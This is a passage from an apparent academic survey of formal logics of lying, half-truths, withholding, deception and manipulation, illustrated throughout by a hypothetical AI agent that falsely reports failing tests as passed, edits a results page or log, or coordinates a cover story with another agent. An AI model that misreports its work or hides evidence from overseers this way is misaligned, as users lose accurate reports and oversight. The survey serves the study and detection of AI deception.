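A job applicant who keeps quiet about a criminal record so that the employer won't know of it withholds information. Requiring this intention avoids a problem with Icard and Fervari's definition, under which an agent could count as withholding a proposition from everyone who disagreed with it. A definition of lying that requires a statement excludes the applicant's silence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, though some people call such silence a lie of omission. In BIC every lie involves withholding, because someone who says that the tests passed, and wants the hearer to believe it, also keeps quiet about the failure and wants the hearer not to believe that the tests failed.

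The formula for withholding requires only that a wants b not to have the belief, so it also covers a householder who won't tell a robber where the valuables are. An AI agent that refuses to give a stranger a password withholds information in the same sense as one that hides failed tests from its user. Unlike the stranger, the user has a right to expect the information, but Sakama and colleagues acknowledge that BIC cannot express expectations, promises or obligations.

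Their term for a palter is a half-truth. A man who hopes to marry tells his girlfriend that he has a permanent job. The company is almost bankrupt, but he doesn't mention this, because he wants her to conclude that his income is stable. If σ is what he says and δ is the false conclusion, the definition is:

HT_ab(σ, δ) = C_ab σ ∧ B_a σ ∧ I_a B_b σ ∧ ¬B_a B_b δ ∧ B_a B_b(σ → δ) ∧ B_a ¬δ ∧ ¬C_ab ¬δ ∧ I_a B_b δ

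The first three conditions mean that the speaker sincerely says σ and wants the listener to believe it. He also does not believe that she already accepts δ, but believes that she takes σ to imply δ. He believes δ is false, doesn't tell her so, and intends her to believe δ.

Agent a's remark "Every test I ran passed" fits the same formula, with "The whole suite passed" as δ. If a doesn't foresee the misunderstanding, B_a B_b(σ → δ) is false. If a foresees it but doesn't want it, that condition holds but I_a B_b δ does not. Belief updates alone could not distinguish this second case from one in which a wants b to believe δ.

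Sakama and colleagues advise agents to prefer a half-truth to silence, silence to a bluff, and a bluff to a lie when either would achieve the same objective. They suggest that someone who catches an agent in a half-truth might still trust it not to lie. This ranking compares the acts as communication and leaves out their consequences. A user who approves a broken program because of a half-truth is no better off than one who approves it because of a lie, and the half-truth is harder to catch.

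### Lying for a purpose

People usually lie in order to achieve something else. The formula for a lie about σ with the objective φ is:

O-LIE_ab(σ, φ) = I_a B_b φ ∧ ¬B_a B_b φ ∧ B_a B_b(σ → φ) ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ C_ab σ

For example, a salesperson wants a customer to buy a product and does not think the customer has decided to. The salesperson believes the customer would buy it if it were of high quality, believes it is not, and says that it is. BIC has to express the purpose as a belief, so in the formula the salesperson intends the customer to believe "I will buy it."

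The objective does not have to be false. Suppose agent a believes that its repair works and that the tests failed only because the test server is faulty. Agent a might say "The tests passed" so that b will believe the repair works. Here a lies about the tests to give b a belief that a considers true.

The formula also doesn't require the speaker to want the hearer to believe the lie itself. For example, a woman falsely tells a telephone salesperson that she has something on the stove because she wants him to think she can't talk. Sakama and colleagues point out that she doesn't necessarily care whether he believes she is cooking. But the formula only covers a hearer who would reason from her statement being true. If he recognizes the excuse and takes the hint, he is reasoning from the fact that she said it, which the formula doesn't cover.

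### Two theorems about assertions

If a communicates σ and intends b to believe it, then a is sincere, lying or intentionally bluffing. The proof uses van Ditmarsch's three-way division, in which a believes σ, believes ¬σ or believes neither. If a's beliefs are consistent, only one of these cases can hold.

Once an evaluator has established that an AI model asserted σ and intended someone to believe it, the evaluator only needs to determine whether the model believes σ and whether it believes ¬σ. Showing that it doesn't believe σ rules out sincerity but doesn't prove a lie, because it may not believe ¬σ either. The classification doesn't cover assertions made without the intention to be believed. For example, an agent that believes the tests failed and writes that they passed, without intending anyone to believe it, is not sincere, lying or bluffing. The classification also applies only to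 the stated sentence, so half-truths count as sincere.

Language models may also violate the assumption of consistency. A model may affirm σ when an evaluator asks one way and deny it when the evaluator asks another way. If both answers express beliefs, its assertion of σ is both sincere and a lie. To apply the theorem, the evaluator must first decide which answer to treat as the model's belief.

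The other theorem is that a liar always believes that it is lying. This follows because a liar believes that it meets each condition in the definition. If a communicates σ, it believes that it does. If it believes ¬σ, then by positive introspection it believes that it believes ¬σ. If it intends b to believe σ, it believes that it has this intention. An agent that believes each condition holds also believes their conjunction, so a believes LIE_ab(σ).

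Similarly, if an agent is not lying, at least one condition in the definition does not hold, and the axioms guarantee that the agent believes it does not hold. So in BIC an agent is always right about whether it is lying.

The theorem that a liar believes it is lying holds only because the axioms give agents perfect insight into their own beliefs, intentions and messages. It is not evidence that neural networks have such insight. If the theorem applied to AI models, a monitor could search a model's internal states for the belief that it is lying, instead of establishing the message, the disbelief and the intention separately. An honest answer to "Did you lie?" would also settle the matter, though a model that knew it had lied could lie again when asked. But a model might satisfy all three conditions for lying without representing that it is lying, and the monitor would then not find that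 belief.

### From lying to deceiving

The estate agent who lies about the parquet satisfies the formula for a lie whether or not the carpenter believes him. To define deception, Sakama and colleagues add a causal operator. The formula φ ⇒ ψ means that ψ is a consequence of φ, and it can only be true if φ and ψ are both true. Deception by lying is then:

DecLie_ab(σ) = LIE_ab(σ) ⇒ B_b σ

Agent a deceives b by lying if the lie causes b to believe σ. Deception by bluffing or half-truth is defined in the same way. To deceive by withholding σ, the agent must cause b to believe ¬σ. This is a stronger result than the agent intended, since withholding only requires wanting b not to believe σ.

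These definitions do not require b's new belief to be false. The formula therefore counts Sartre's prisoner as deceiving the guards about where his comrade is, even though their belief is true. Sakama and colleagues describe deception as causing a false belief, and adding ¬σ to the formula would exclude such cases.

Earlier definitions had other gaps. In 2003 Barry O'Neill defined deception as:

I_a B_b σ ∧ B_a ¬σ ∧ B_b σ

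Under O'Neill's definition, agent a deceives b about σ if a intends b to believe σ, a believes that σ is false, and b does believe σ. This doesn't require a to do anything. Suppose a believes the tests failed but plans to tell b that they passed. Before a writes to b, b sees an old passing result on the test server and believes it. By the definition, a has already deceived b. Sakama and colleagues call this "rather odd", and it would be a more serious problem in an incident report, because a would get the blame for a belief that the server caused.

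In the late 1990s, Firozabadi and colleagues were trying to detect fraud in trade procedures. They defined deception as B_a ¬σ ∧ E_a B_b σ, or the same with ¬B_a σ in place of B_a ¬σ, where E_a means "a brings it about that". The weakness of this definition is that it requires a to act, but not to intend the result. They also counted attempts as deceptive, so a liar whom nobody believed would still be a deceiver. Heidenreich found that none of the formulas for deception in the review met all the philosophical conditions.

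Georg Meggle's formula from 2000 came close to defining deception. It requires the deceiver's intention and disbelief, a message m, and the conditional C_ab m → B_b σ, which says that if a communicates m to b, then b believes σ. Heidenreich objects that people can deceive without communicating. Also, if the conditional is the ordinary one of propositional logic, it is true whenever b believes σ, even if the message had nothing to do with that belief, so causation needs a separate operator. *Towards a Logical Analysis of Misleading and Trust Erosion*, which distinguishes 81 variants of misleading, likewise concludes that a theory of misleading should include causality, along with belief, desire and intention.

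The conditional ⇒ may be too weak to express that a lie brought about a belief. For Sakama and colleagues, φ ⇒ ψ is true if ψ holds in every world that the model selects in which φ holds. By itself, that condition doesn't cover worlds where a stays silent. If b would have believed that the tests passed whatever a said, the lie would still seem to count as bringing about b's belief. In *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli use causal models that can be used to compute what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

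Sakama's later work focuses on causation. *A Causal Theory of Speech Acts* (Sakama, 2017) sets out causal relations between utterances, beliefs and the truth of sentences, and distinguishes whether an utterance is true from whether the speaker believes it. Sakama then developed an epistemic causal logic in which every belief has a time. Its formulas can refer separately to b's beliefs before and after the message, which BIC cannot do.

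In this logic, as in Sakama's earlier account, an agent can deceive by lying, bluffing, telling the truth or staying silent. The basic definition no longer requires intention, and intentional deception is a special case. An evaluator could therefore establish that a's message caused b's false belief before addressing the harder question of whether a intended it.

The later logic also covers false information that passes from one person to another. If agent a lies to a supervising agent, which repeats the report to user b in good faith, b believes something false because of a's lie. BIC's formula for deception does not apply to a and b, because a communicated nothing to b. This arrangement is likely to be common where agents report to other agents.

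### Agents that believe every consequence

BIC has the problem of logical omniscience three times over, because belief, intention and communication all extend to every logical consequence.

For belief, the result can be a false accusation of lying. Suppose agent a reads that the test program ended with exit code 1 and believes that exit code 1 means failure, but doesn't infer that the tests failed. It reports that they passed. Most people would call this a careless mistake. In BIC, however, a believes that the tests failed, so a is lying if it intends b to believe the report.

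Communicating one lie therefore also communicates countless other statements. When a lies by saying that the tests passed, it also communicates "The tests passed or it is raining in Lima." This second statement is sincere if a believes that it is raining in Lima, another lie if a believes that it is not, and an intentional bluff if a has no idea. A count of the lies in a transcript is therefore meaningless unless it covers only the sentences that the agent wrote.

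Omniscience also keeps some obvious lies from counting as lies. Sakama and colleagues prove that nobody can lie about a logical truth or a contradiction. The same goes for mathematical statements, which in a possible-worlds model are normally true in every world or in none. An AI system that finds a counterexample to a conjecture but tells a mathematician that the conjecture is true would therefore not be lying. The modeller can avoid this by treating the conjecture as a basic proposition that is true in some worlds and false in others, but the model then leaves out the conjecture's logical connections to everything else.

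One reply is to accept the idealization where it is harmless. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the task as balancing idealization against the agents' logical abilities. It also discusses hyperintensional logics, which let an agent take different attitudes to logically equivalent sentences.

Another reply is to abandon possible worlds. Fowler and colleagues use the Cognitive Event Calculus, which defines belief through rules of inference. Forming a belief is an action the agent can perform at a given time, so the agent that never connects the exit code with failure does not believe that the tests failed. This gives the right result, but the evaluator has to find out which inferences the agent made.

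Sakama's *Dishonest Reasoning by Abduction* represents dishonest agents as logic programs. In a simplified version that Heidenreich describes, an agent has a knowledge base and a stock of disinformation that the knowledge base does not support. To reach the conclusion it wants, the agent can ignore some of its knowledge and add some of the disinformation. It lies if the knowledge base refutes anything it adds, and bluffs if it adds something but the knowledge base refutes none of it. If it only ignores knowledge, it withholds information. A computer can apply this test to a program whose knowledge is stored explicitly. But the test still assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, because "refutes" covers contradictions that the agent has never noticed.

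### Side effects that count as intended

In *Hyperintensional Intention*, Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) argue that closure under consequence is a more serious problem for intention than for belief. It may be reasonable to idealize believers as perfect reasoners, but even a perfect reasoner does not intend everything that follows from what it intends. In a standard example, a dental patient intends to get a filling and knows that it will hurt, but does not intend to be in pain.

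BIC gets this case wrong if the modeller includes no worlds with painless fillings. Every world that fits the patient's intention then contains pain, so the patient counts as intending it. This error is not automatic. An agent in BIC intends the logical consequences of what it intends, but "fillings hurt" is not a truth of logic, and believing it is not enough to make the patient intend the pain.

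The same thing can happen with half-truths. Suppose a has only one line for its report and writes "Every test I ran passed." It wants b to believe exactly that, but expects b to conclude that the whole suite passed. If b draws this conclusion in every world of the model where b believes the report, then a counts as intending b to draw it. If the modeller adds a world where b reads the sentence carefully, with an intention arrow leading to it from a's world, a no longer has that intention. The agent may be the same in both cases, so an accusation of deliberate deception could depend on which worlds the modeller thought to include.

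Some logicians restrict an agent's intentions to propositions that the agent is aware of. Khaitovich and Özgün reply that this doesn't help, since a patient who intends to get a filling is fully aware of the pain. Beddor and Goldstein treat each intention as an answer to a question about what to do, which divides the possible worlds into options. An agent can intend a proposition only if choosing among these options settles whether it is true. A patient deciding whether to get a filling might be in pain either way, because an untreated tooth can hurt too. The choice therefore doesn't settle whether the patient will be in pain, so the patient does not intend the pain. *Contrastive Intentions* proposes instead that an agent always intends to do one thing rather than another.

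Khaitovich and Özgün object that dividing up worlds cannot distinguish propositions that are true in exactly the same worlds. They imagine a citizen who pays taxes to a monarch who always spends the money on ceremonies. She knows that the worlds where she pays her taxes are exactly the worlds where her taxes fund ceremonies, yet she intends to pay her taxes without intending to fund ceremonies.

In their own logic, a decision problem is a basic object, and each proposition has a set of problems that it helps to solve. An agent intends a proposition if it meets two conditions:

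- The proposition is true in every world that fits the agent's intention.
- The proposition helps to solve the problem that the agent is working on.

Both are true of paying the taxes, but only the first is true of funding the ceremonies.

This classifies the one-line report sensibly. If a was working out how to fit the results into one line, b's misunderstanding was a side effect, but if a was working out how to get b to approve the repair, the misunderstanding was part of the solution and a intended it. But an evaluator has to find out which problem a was working on, and a's instructions may fit either. The logic also needs to be extended before it can define lying, because with only one agent and no belief operator it cannot express that a intends b to believe σ.

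## Manipulation and deception as things an agent can bring about

In van Ditmarsch's logic, a lie by agent a and a fault on the test server can change user b's arrows in the same way, although only the lie is an action by a. Sakama and colleagues added a causal operator to distinguish the two. Other logicians start from action, using logics of agency to describe what an agent makes true by its choice and logics of strategic ability to describe what it could make true if it tried.

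### What an agent sees to

STIT logics are named after the phrase "sees to it that". They represent time as a tree, in which several histories, or complete courses of events, pass through the present moment. An agent's choice rules out some of these histories but rarely leaves only one, because other agents are choosing too. The formula □φ means that φ is true in every history through the present moment, so nobody can now prevent it.

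Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs*, use two operators from this tradition:

- [a cstit]φ: a makes a choice that guarantees φ, whatever the others choose.
- [a dstit]φ: a makes such a choice, and φ was not inevitable. In symbols, this is [a cstit]φ ∧ ¬□φ.

Xφ means that φ holds in the next state. Suppose that b believes whatever a reports. By reporting a pass at w0, a guarantees that b will believe p, the proposition that the tests passed. If a reported the failure instead, b would not believe p. So [a dstit]X B_b p is true. Now suppose that b trusts the server's display over anything a writes, and that the display is stuck on an old pass. Then b will believe p whatever a does, so [a dstit]X B_b p is false, which is the right answer about the faulty server.

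The formula [a dstit]X B_b p can be true even when b would have believed p without a's report. Suppose p is the claim that the tests passed, and a colleague is about to tell b the same thing and would be believed. The colleague could still decide to keep quiet, so in some history b never comes to believe p, and the formula is true. The problem is that "b could have failed to believe p" is a weaker condition than "b would have failed to believe p without a's report", and STIT has no way to compute what would have happened.

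STIT also has trouble distinguishing side effects from deliberate results. Lorini and Sartor, who used it to model how one agent's choices affect another's rational choices, count a result as deliberate if the agent sees to it and it was not inevitable. Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, give the counterexample of a driver who crashes a car to collect the insurance and kills someone on the road. The driver's choice guaranteed the death, which was not inevitable, so by this definition the driver killed the person deliberately. Leturc and Bonnet think only the crash was deliberate.

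### Manipulation, operator by operator

Their own logic keeps results and deliberate results apart. Besides belief (B_a) and knowledge (K_a), it has two operators for action:

- E_a φ: a's actions lead to φ, possibly as a side effect.
- E^d_a φ: a deliberately brings about φ.

E_a is defined with arrows, as belief is, but E^d_a uses a list. For each world, the modeller lists the sets of worlds that a deliberately brings about there, and E^d_a φ is true at that world if the set of worlds where φ holds is on the list. The driver's list can therefore include the crash without including the death. Logicians call this a "brings it about that", or BIAT, operator. It still can't distinguish two propositions that are true in exactly the same worlds, so it couldn't represent Khaitovich and Özgün's taxpayer, who intends to pay her taxes but not to fund the monarch's ceremonies.

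A few axioms govern the list. Nobody deliberately brings about a tautology. Whatever an agent deliberately brings about is true, so a failed attempt doesn't count. An agent that deliberately brings about each of φ and ψ also deliberately brings about both together, but the reverse does not hold. For example, someone who deliberately eats a hazelnut cake does not deliberately eat the dough and deliberately eat the hazelnuts. Agents always know what they are and are not deliberately bringing about, which is as strong an assumption about self-knowledge as the one in BIC.

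For Leturc and Bonnet, to manipulate someone is to deliberately use them as an instrument while making sure to hide this from them. They kept this definition in a longer article, *Reasoning about manipulation in multi-agent systems* (2022). Let q mean that b's program includes a's repair, so that E_b q means that b's actions, such as clicking "approve", put it there. Then a manipulates b into approving the repair if:

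⋁_{ψ∈Σ} E^d_a(E_b q ∧ ¬K_b E^d_a E_b q ∧ ψ)

Inside the formula, E^d_a E_b q means that a deliberately gets b to approve, and ¬K_b E^d_a E_b q means that b does not know this. Because b's ignorance is inside the outer E^d_a, it must be part of what a deliberately brings about, not luck. The ψ stands for anything else that a brings about in the same act. It is needed because deliberately bringing about a whole does not imply deliberately bringing about its parts. Σ is the finite set of formulas that the agents can reason about, and the big ⋁ means that the formula is true for at least one ψ in Σ.

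Manipulation has eight versions, depending on whether the manipulator gets the victim to do something or prevents the victim from doing it, whether the victim acts deliberately, and whether the manipulator keeps the victim from knowing about the influence or from believing it exists. In an eclipse attack, for example, a hacker cuts a computer off from the rest of its network and makes sure the computer does not believe it is under attack.

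The same operators define the neighbouring notions. The table leaves out ψ.

| Notion | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | E^d_a(E_b q ∧ ¬K_b E^d_a E_b q) | a gets b to approve the repair, and b thinks the idea was its own |
| Coercion | E^d_a(E^d_b q ∧ K_b E^d_a E^d_b q) | a threatens to delete b's files unless b approves |
| Persuasion | E^d_a B_b p | a gets b to believe that the tests passed |
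| Deception by hiding the source | E^d_a(B_b p ∧ ¬K_b E^d_a B_b p) | a secretly edits the results page to show a pass |
| Deception by credible lie | B_a ¬p ∧ E^d_a(B_b p ∧ ¬K_b B_a ¬p) | a saw the failure and reports a pass, and b believes it |

Manipulation and coercion aim at what b does, while persuasion and deception aim at what b believes. In coercion b knows about the influence, but in manipulation b does not. A robber's threat, for example, is coercion because it works only if the victim knows about the gun.

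But the formula for coercion seems too broad, because it has no term for pressure. Suppose the tests really did pass, and a openly asks b to approve the repair and gives good reasons. This meets the formula, because a deliberately gets b to approve deliberately and makes sure that b knows it. The same problem appears in Leturc and Bonnet's own model, where a customer buys a product without trusting the seller, knowing that the seller meant to bring this about. They conclude that the seller coerced him, though nobody threatened him.

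The first difficulty with concealment is that the formula sometimes requires the wrong thing to be hidden. Leturc and Bonnet say that ordinary advertising is not manipulation, because everyone knows what it is for, but that advertising with subliminal images is. Yet a viewer of the subliminal advertisement may know that the company is getting people to buy without knowing how, and E^d_a represents only results. Similarly, in the lie about the tests, if b knows that a wrote the report to get the repair approved, then a has not manipulated b by this formula, whatever the report said.

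The other difficulty is whether manipulation has to be hidden. Cohen's *Manipulation and Deception* (2018) points to everyday emotional manipulation that nobody conceals and that the victim sometimes cooperates with. A person whose mother says "Don't worry about me, I'll just sit here in the dark" usually knows that she is manipulating them. If such cases count, concealment is common in manipulation but not part of its definition.

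The formulas for deception also have gaps. Hiding the source counts as deception even if it creates no false belief, so a whistleblower who anonymously gives a newspaper true information deceives it. A credible lie requires the hearer to believe it, so the estate agent's lie to the carpenter about the parquet doesn't count as one. Any way of deliberately producing a belief counts as persuasion, so Andrew persuades Ben that vampires exist by operating on his brain. Leturc and Bonnet deliberately leave the means out of their definitions because people manipulate in so many ways, from rumours to emotional blackmail. Researchers who study language models tend to define these notions by the means. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) describes persuasion as supplying information, arguments or framings that the target takes into its reasoning, and deception as feeding false inputs into that reasoning.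 *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) defines deception as manipulation that works through false beliefs. Comparing rates of "manipulation" across studies therefore requires checking which definition each study used.

One theorem of the logic is useful where agents report to other agents. If a deliberately gets c to bring something about, then a brings it about too:

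E^d_a E_c φ → E_a φ

The proof has two steps. If a deliberately brings something about, a's actions lead to it, so E_a E_c φ holds. Anything c brings about is true, so E_a φ follows. If a deliberately gets a supervising agent to convince b that the tests passed, b's belief is a result of a's actions, even if a never wrote to b. But the theorem proves only E_a, so it doesn't establish that a deliberately deceived b.

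### Gradual manipulation in a dialogue

A target may change its mind over several steps. *Formal Verification of Manipulation Dialogues* (Brännström, Sakama and Nieves, 2025) defines manipulation by intent, concealment and a change of belief, and gives each argument in a conversation a strength between 0 and 1. It applies this to the case of a man who told a chatbot that he thought his purpose was to assassinate the Queen of England, and who later went to prison for attempting it. The chatbot called this purpose "very wise" and, when he asked why, told him that he was very well trained.

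In the model, his belief in his purpose starts at 0.2, and any value above 0.3 counts as believing. The chatbot's praise raises his belief to 0.8, his question lowers it to 0.4, and the answer brings it back to 0.8. The model classifies the exchange as successful manipulation, "very wise" as a lie, and "very well trained" as a bluff.

The change in the man's belief is the most plausible part of this analysis. The rest depends on beliefs that Brännström and colleagues assign to the chatbot. They treat the arguments as observable and the beliefs as unobservable, and "very wise" is a lie only because they assume that the chatbot disbelieved it. They also assume that the man disbelieved his own opening statement, which makes it a lie. Assigning different beliefs would fit the same transcript and lead to a different verdict.

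### From a changed belief to a changed choice

Leturc and Bonnet's formulas don't explain how a false belief about tests leads b to approve a repair. Bonnet and colleagues supply this link. In their logic each history is good, neutral or bad for each agent. An optimistic agent picks the option whose best plausible outcome is at least as good as the best outcome of any other option, and a pessimistic agent compares the worst outcomes instead. Their main definitions are:

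Persuades(a, b, φ) = K^post_a [a dstit] X B_b φ

Influences(a, b, φ) = K^post_a [a dstit] X [b rstit] φ

Deceives(a, b, φ) = Persuades(a, b, φ) ∧ B_a X ¬φ

K^post_a stands for what agent a knows given the choice it is making, and [b rstit]φ means that agent b, if rational, sees to it that φ. Agent a persuades b of φ if a knowingly sees to it that b will believe φ. This is deception if a also believes that φ will be false.

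They then prove that persuasion can produce influence. Suppose a persuades b that approving the repair may turn out well and that no other option will, and a knows that b will be optimistic and free to approve. Then a influences b to approve. The proof is simple, because an optimist takes the only option that offers a good outcome.

In their example, a bot sells John a painkiller by telling him that it isn't addictive, which the bot knows is false. John concludes that taking it is his only good option, and takes it. His wife Ann then hides the pills. The bot influences John by changing what he believes, while Ann influences him by changing what he can do.

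They also distinguish malevolent, benevolent and reckless deception. The bot's deception is malevolent because it believes that if John believes the claim, things will go badly for him. An atheist philosopher who tells people that good behaviour will get them into heaven, thinking the belief is good for them, deceives benevolently. A reckless deceiver doesn't know whether the belief will be good or bad for the person deceived. But the "if" here is the one used in propositional logic, which makes an "if" statement true whenever its second part is true. A nurse who tells a dying patient a comforting lie may believe that things will go badly for the patient whatever he believes. The lie then meets the condition for malevolence, even though the nurse is being kind.

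A larger problem is that Bonnet and colleagues describe persuasion as intentional, while their formula refers only to knowledge. The agent that says "Every test I ran passed" may foresee b's misunderstanding without wanting it. It still knowingly sees to it that b will believe the whole suite passed, and it believes this is false, so by their definition it deceives b. BIC's formula for half-truths distinguishes this agent from one that wants b to be misled. However, an evaluator who uses the definition by Bonnet and colleagues doesn't have to establish whether the agent wanted to mislead b, and many users would feel deceived either way.

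### Having a strategy

While the STIT formulas above describe choices that an agent is making, logics of strategic ability describe choices that an agent could make. Their models are graphs in which nodes are states of a system and each arrow is labelled with the actions that all the agents take at once. A strategy specifies what an agent does after each possible history. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩Xφ means that a has a strategy that makes φ true in the next state, whatever the other agents do. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which *Playing to Learn, or to Keep Secret* (2023) introduces from scratch, also has operators for "always from now on" (G), "now or at some time in the future" (F) and "until" (U). Strategy logic adds names for strategies, so that a formula can refer to the same strategy twice.

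Combining ability with belief gives a formula for the power to deceive:

⟨⟨a⟩⟩X(¬p ∧ B_b p)

In words, a has a strategy that leads to a state where p is false and b believes p. This formula is an illustration built from standard operators, not a published definition of deception. In the running example, it is true at w0 if b accepts reports, because a can report a pass, after which b believes p although p is still false.

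The formula requires a to have a strategy that works no matter what the other agents do. If b could open the test log and see the failure, a has no such strategy and the formula is false, even if b never opens the log. A proof that a lacks this ability therefore gives a careless user little protection. A more useful guarantee is ⟨⟨b⟩⟩G¬(¬p ∧ B_b p), which means that b has a strategy for never falsely believing p, although b still has to know the strategy and follow it.

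Agents also have to act on what they know. Suppose some users read only a's summary and others read only the results page, and a has time to falsify only one of them. If a can't tell which kind of user b is, one of its two options would work, but a doesn't know which. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (2016) distinguishes "subjective" ability, which requires a strategy that succeeds from every state the agent considers possible, from "objective" ability, which requires only one that succeeds from the actual state. Agent a has the objective ability to deceive b but not the subjective one. Subjective ability better fits the idea of a competent deceiver, but objective ability seems more relevant to safety, because an agent that writes thousands of reports can deceive some users by guessing.

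Two deceivers also have to coordinate. Ghaderi, Levesque and Lesperance point out that a team may be unable to do this when it has several plans that would each work but that fail if members follow different ones. Two agents could convince b that the tests passed either immediately or after a restart, but if each picks a different story, b will notice. Preventing them from agreeing on a story beforehand could therefore remove an ability that each of them would have alone.

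### Who knows whose strategy

Whether a's report deceives b depends on what b knows about how a chooses its reports. Most logics of strategy handle this badly. Some assume that agents know nothing about each other's strategies, and others assume that they know everything. In *Reasoning About Agents That May Know Other Agents' Strategies*, Belardinelli, Knight and colleagues (2021) found that some logics mix the two assumptions inconsistently. Their own logic lets the modeller specify, for each agent, whose strategies it knows.

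They illustrate the difference with matching pennies. Player 1 lays down a hidden coin, then player 2 lays down another, trying to match it. Player 2 can guarantee a match only if she knows player 1's strategy, because she can then work out which way up the hidden coin is without seeing it.

The same reasoning limits deceivers. Suppose a's strategy is to report a pass whatever happens, and b knows this. The report then rules out nothing, because a would have sent it in both worlds, so b still considers w0 possible. Whatever the sender's strategy, a hearer who knows it keeps every world in which the sender would have sent that message, and the actual world is always one of them. So a can keep b ignorant about the tests, but can't make it believe anything false about them unless b was already mistaken about something else. Economists reach a related result for equilibrium play in signalling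 games, where receivers correctly anticipate how senders behave.

So a can deceive such a b only if b doesn't know a's strategy, but that isn't enough. If b has no idea whether a is honest or always reports a pass, b will still consider w0 possible and believe nothing new. To end up believing p, b must mistakenly rule out the strategy a is using. Van Ditmarsch's rule builds in this mistake, because his hearers take every announcement to be sincere.

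Huang and van der Meyden (2014), in *An Epistemic Strategy Logic*, make strategies part of the state of the system, so that formulas can refer to them directly. Writing σ(a) for a's strategy, they can express that b knows which strategy a is using:

∃x(e_σ(a)(x) ∧ K_b e_σ(a)(x))

Here x is some state of the system, and e_σ(a)(x) means that a's strategy is now the same as it is in x. The formula means that a uses the same strategy in every state that b considers possible. Their logic also has an operator D, where D_{b,σ(a)} p means that b could deduce p from its own information if it learned how a chooses its reports. This suggests testing whether a report is misleading by asking whether b would still reach the same conclusion after learning a's strategy. If a always reports a pass, b would not. The test is hard to apply to a language model because a strategy in these logics covers every possible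 history, and nobody can state a model's strategy in a form that a user could reason with.

It can also matter whether a knows that b knows a's strategy. Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, represent such facts as strings of agents. The string "ba" means that b knows a's strategy, and "aba" means that a knows that b does. Their example is the card game Hanabi, in which players cooperate but cannot see their own cards. Player b holds a 1 and player c holds a 2, and the cards must be played in order. Player a tells c about the 2 instead of telling b about the 1. If b knows that a gives this hint only when b has a 1, b can infer that she has one and play it, and c can then play the 2, so one hint is enough for both cards. But a can count on this only if a knows that b knows a's strategy.

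A liar needs the opposite assurance, because agent a can rely on its false report only if it knows that b has not worked out how a reports. If b might have, a has to plan for a user who will ignore the report or check the log. Sierra Miranda and Studer also prove that an agent can fail to know something without knowing that it fails to know it, because an agent that has not learned another's strategy may be unable to rule out that it has learned it. Such cases do not arise if all strategies are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone knows them, and so on. Allowing agents to be unaware of their own ignorance differs from the KD45 picture of belief, where agents are always aware of what they don't believe, and seems closer to the position of a user who has never wondered how the agent decides what to report.

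A deceiver can also lose the ability to deceive partway through. In *Dynamic Hypergames for Synthesis of Deceptive Strategies with Temporal Logic Objectives* (2020), an agent pursues a task that its adversary doesn't fully know. The adversary infers the task from the agent's behavior and adapts to block it. The agent's best strategy is then to keep the adversary's beliefs about the task wrong for as long as this helps. This strategy relies on a model of how the adversary thinks, so the method includes a mechanism that alerts the agent when that model may be wrong. Similarly, the same lie might work on b the first time and fail after b has seen a few programs reported as passing turn out to be broken.

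### Being able to deceive is not deceiving

The obvious objection to defining deception by strategic ability is that an honest agent has the ability too, since anyone who can talk to a person who trusts them can deceive that person. At w0, an agent about to report the failure has the same options as one about to lie, so ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X(¬p ∧ B_b p) is true of both.

This is a decisive objection to a definition. Ability is about what would happen if the agent chose to act, whereas deceiving someone requires making that choice. Bonnet and colleagues distinguish the two by defining "a can do x" as "a does x in at least one history through the present moment", while [a dstit] requires that a is making the choice now. *Inter-Agent Influence* treats deception as a capability, which includes spotting what the target can't verify and keeping a false story consistent. A model that does well on a test of this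 capability has shown that it can deceive when the test calls for it, but the result doesn't show how often it deceives its users.

For safety, though, the ability to deceive may be the right thing to look at. *The Dynamic Turn in Strategy Logics* (Galimullin, Gladyshev et al., 2026) divides the properties that engineers verify into two groups. Functionality properties hold when honest agents can always achieve what the system promises, and safety properties hold when malicious agents cannot do harm. A bank that requires two signatures on large transfers doesn't first establish whether its clerks intend to steal. The formula for the ability to deceive likewise contains no operator for a's beliefs or intentions, which are the hardest facts to establish about a language model. It still requires a model of what b believes.

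Galimullin and colleagues also propose extending strategy logics with operators that change the model, as messages do in dynamic epistemic logic. Their example is a contract for swapping two assets, in which Anna can ensure that the swap goes through. An update that lets either party reject the swap removes this power, which they write as [add_reject]¬φ, where φ describes her power. The analogous claim here would be [send_log]¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩X(¬p ∧ B_b p), meaning that once the test server sends its log straight to b, a can no longer make b falsely believe that the test passed. They also want to determine whether any permitted update could make a safe system unsafe, and to compute repairs automatically. This would suit AI agents, whose operators often give them new tools. So far the proposal is a research agenda, and it leaves out agents' knowledge, so expressing the claim about the log would require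 adding belief to the logic.

Removing a's ability to give b false beliefs altogether is not realistic. That would require b never to believe a about anything b can't check, and a would then be of little use for reporting on its work. The approach makes more sense for particular important facts that b can learn another way, such as test results, which the server can send directly. It is poorly suited to a claim like "I looked for security holes and found none", because no server records how hard a looked.

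Any such proof also covers only the actions in the model. If the modeller forgets to include agent a's permission to edit the log before the server sends it, the system will be proved safe even though agent a can still deceive agent b.

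## Deception defined by cause and counterfactual behaviour

Logics of agency can express that agent a's report guarantees user b's false belief, but not what b would have believed if a had kept quiet. They also need the modeller to stipulate what the agents believe. Ward and colleagues' 2023 definition uses causal models to address both problems. It infers an agent's beliefs and intentions from what the agent does and what it would have done in other circumstances, so it doesn't require looking inside the agent.

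### Games as causal models

The definition applies to structural causal games, which Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, introduced. Such a game is a graph whose arrows stand for causal influence, with three kinds of variable:

- Chance variables describe the environment, such as whether the tests passed.
- Decision variables describe what the agents do, such as a's report and b's approval.
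- Utility variables describe how good the outcome is for each agent.

An arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent observes that variable before deciding. Every variable except the decisions has a function that computes its value from the variables with arrows into it and a hidden source of randomness. For each decision, the agent chooses a policy, which specifies what it does for each thing it might observe. A set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if no agent could do better by changing only its own policy.

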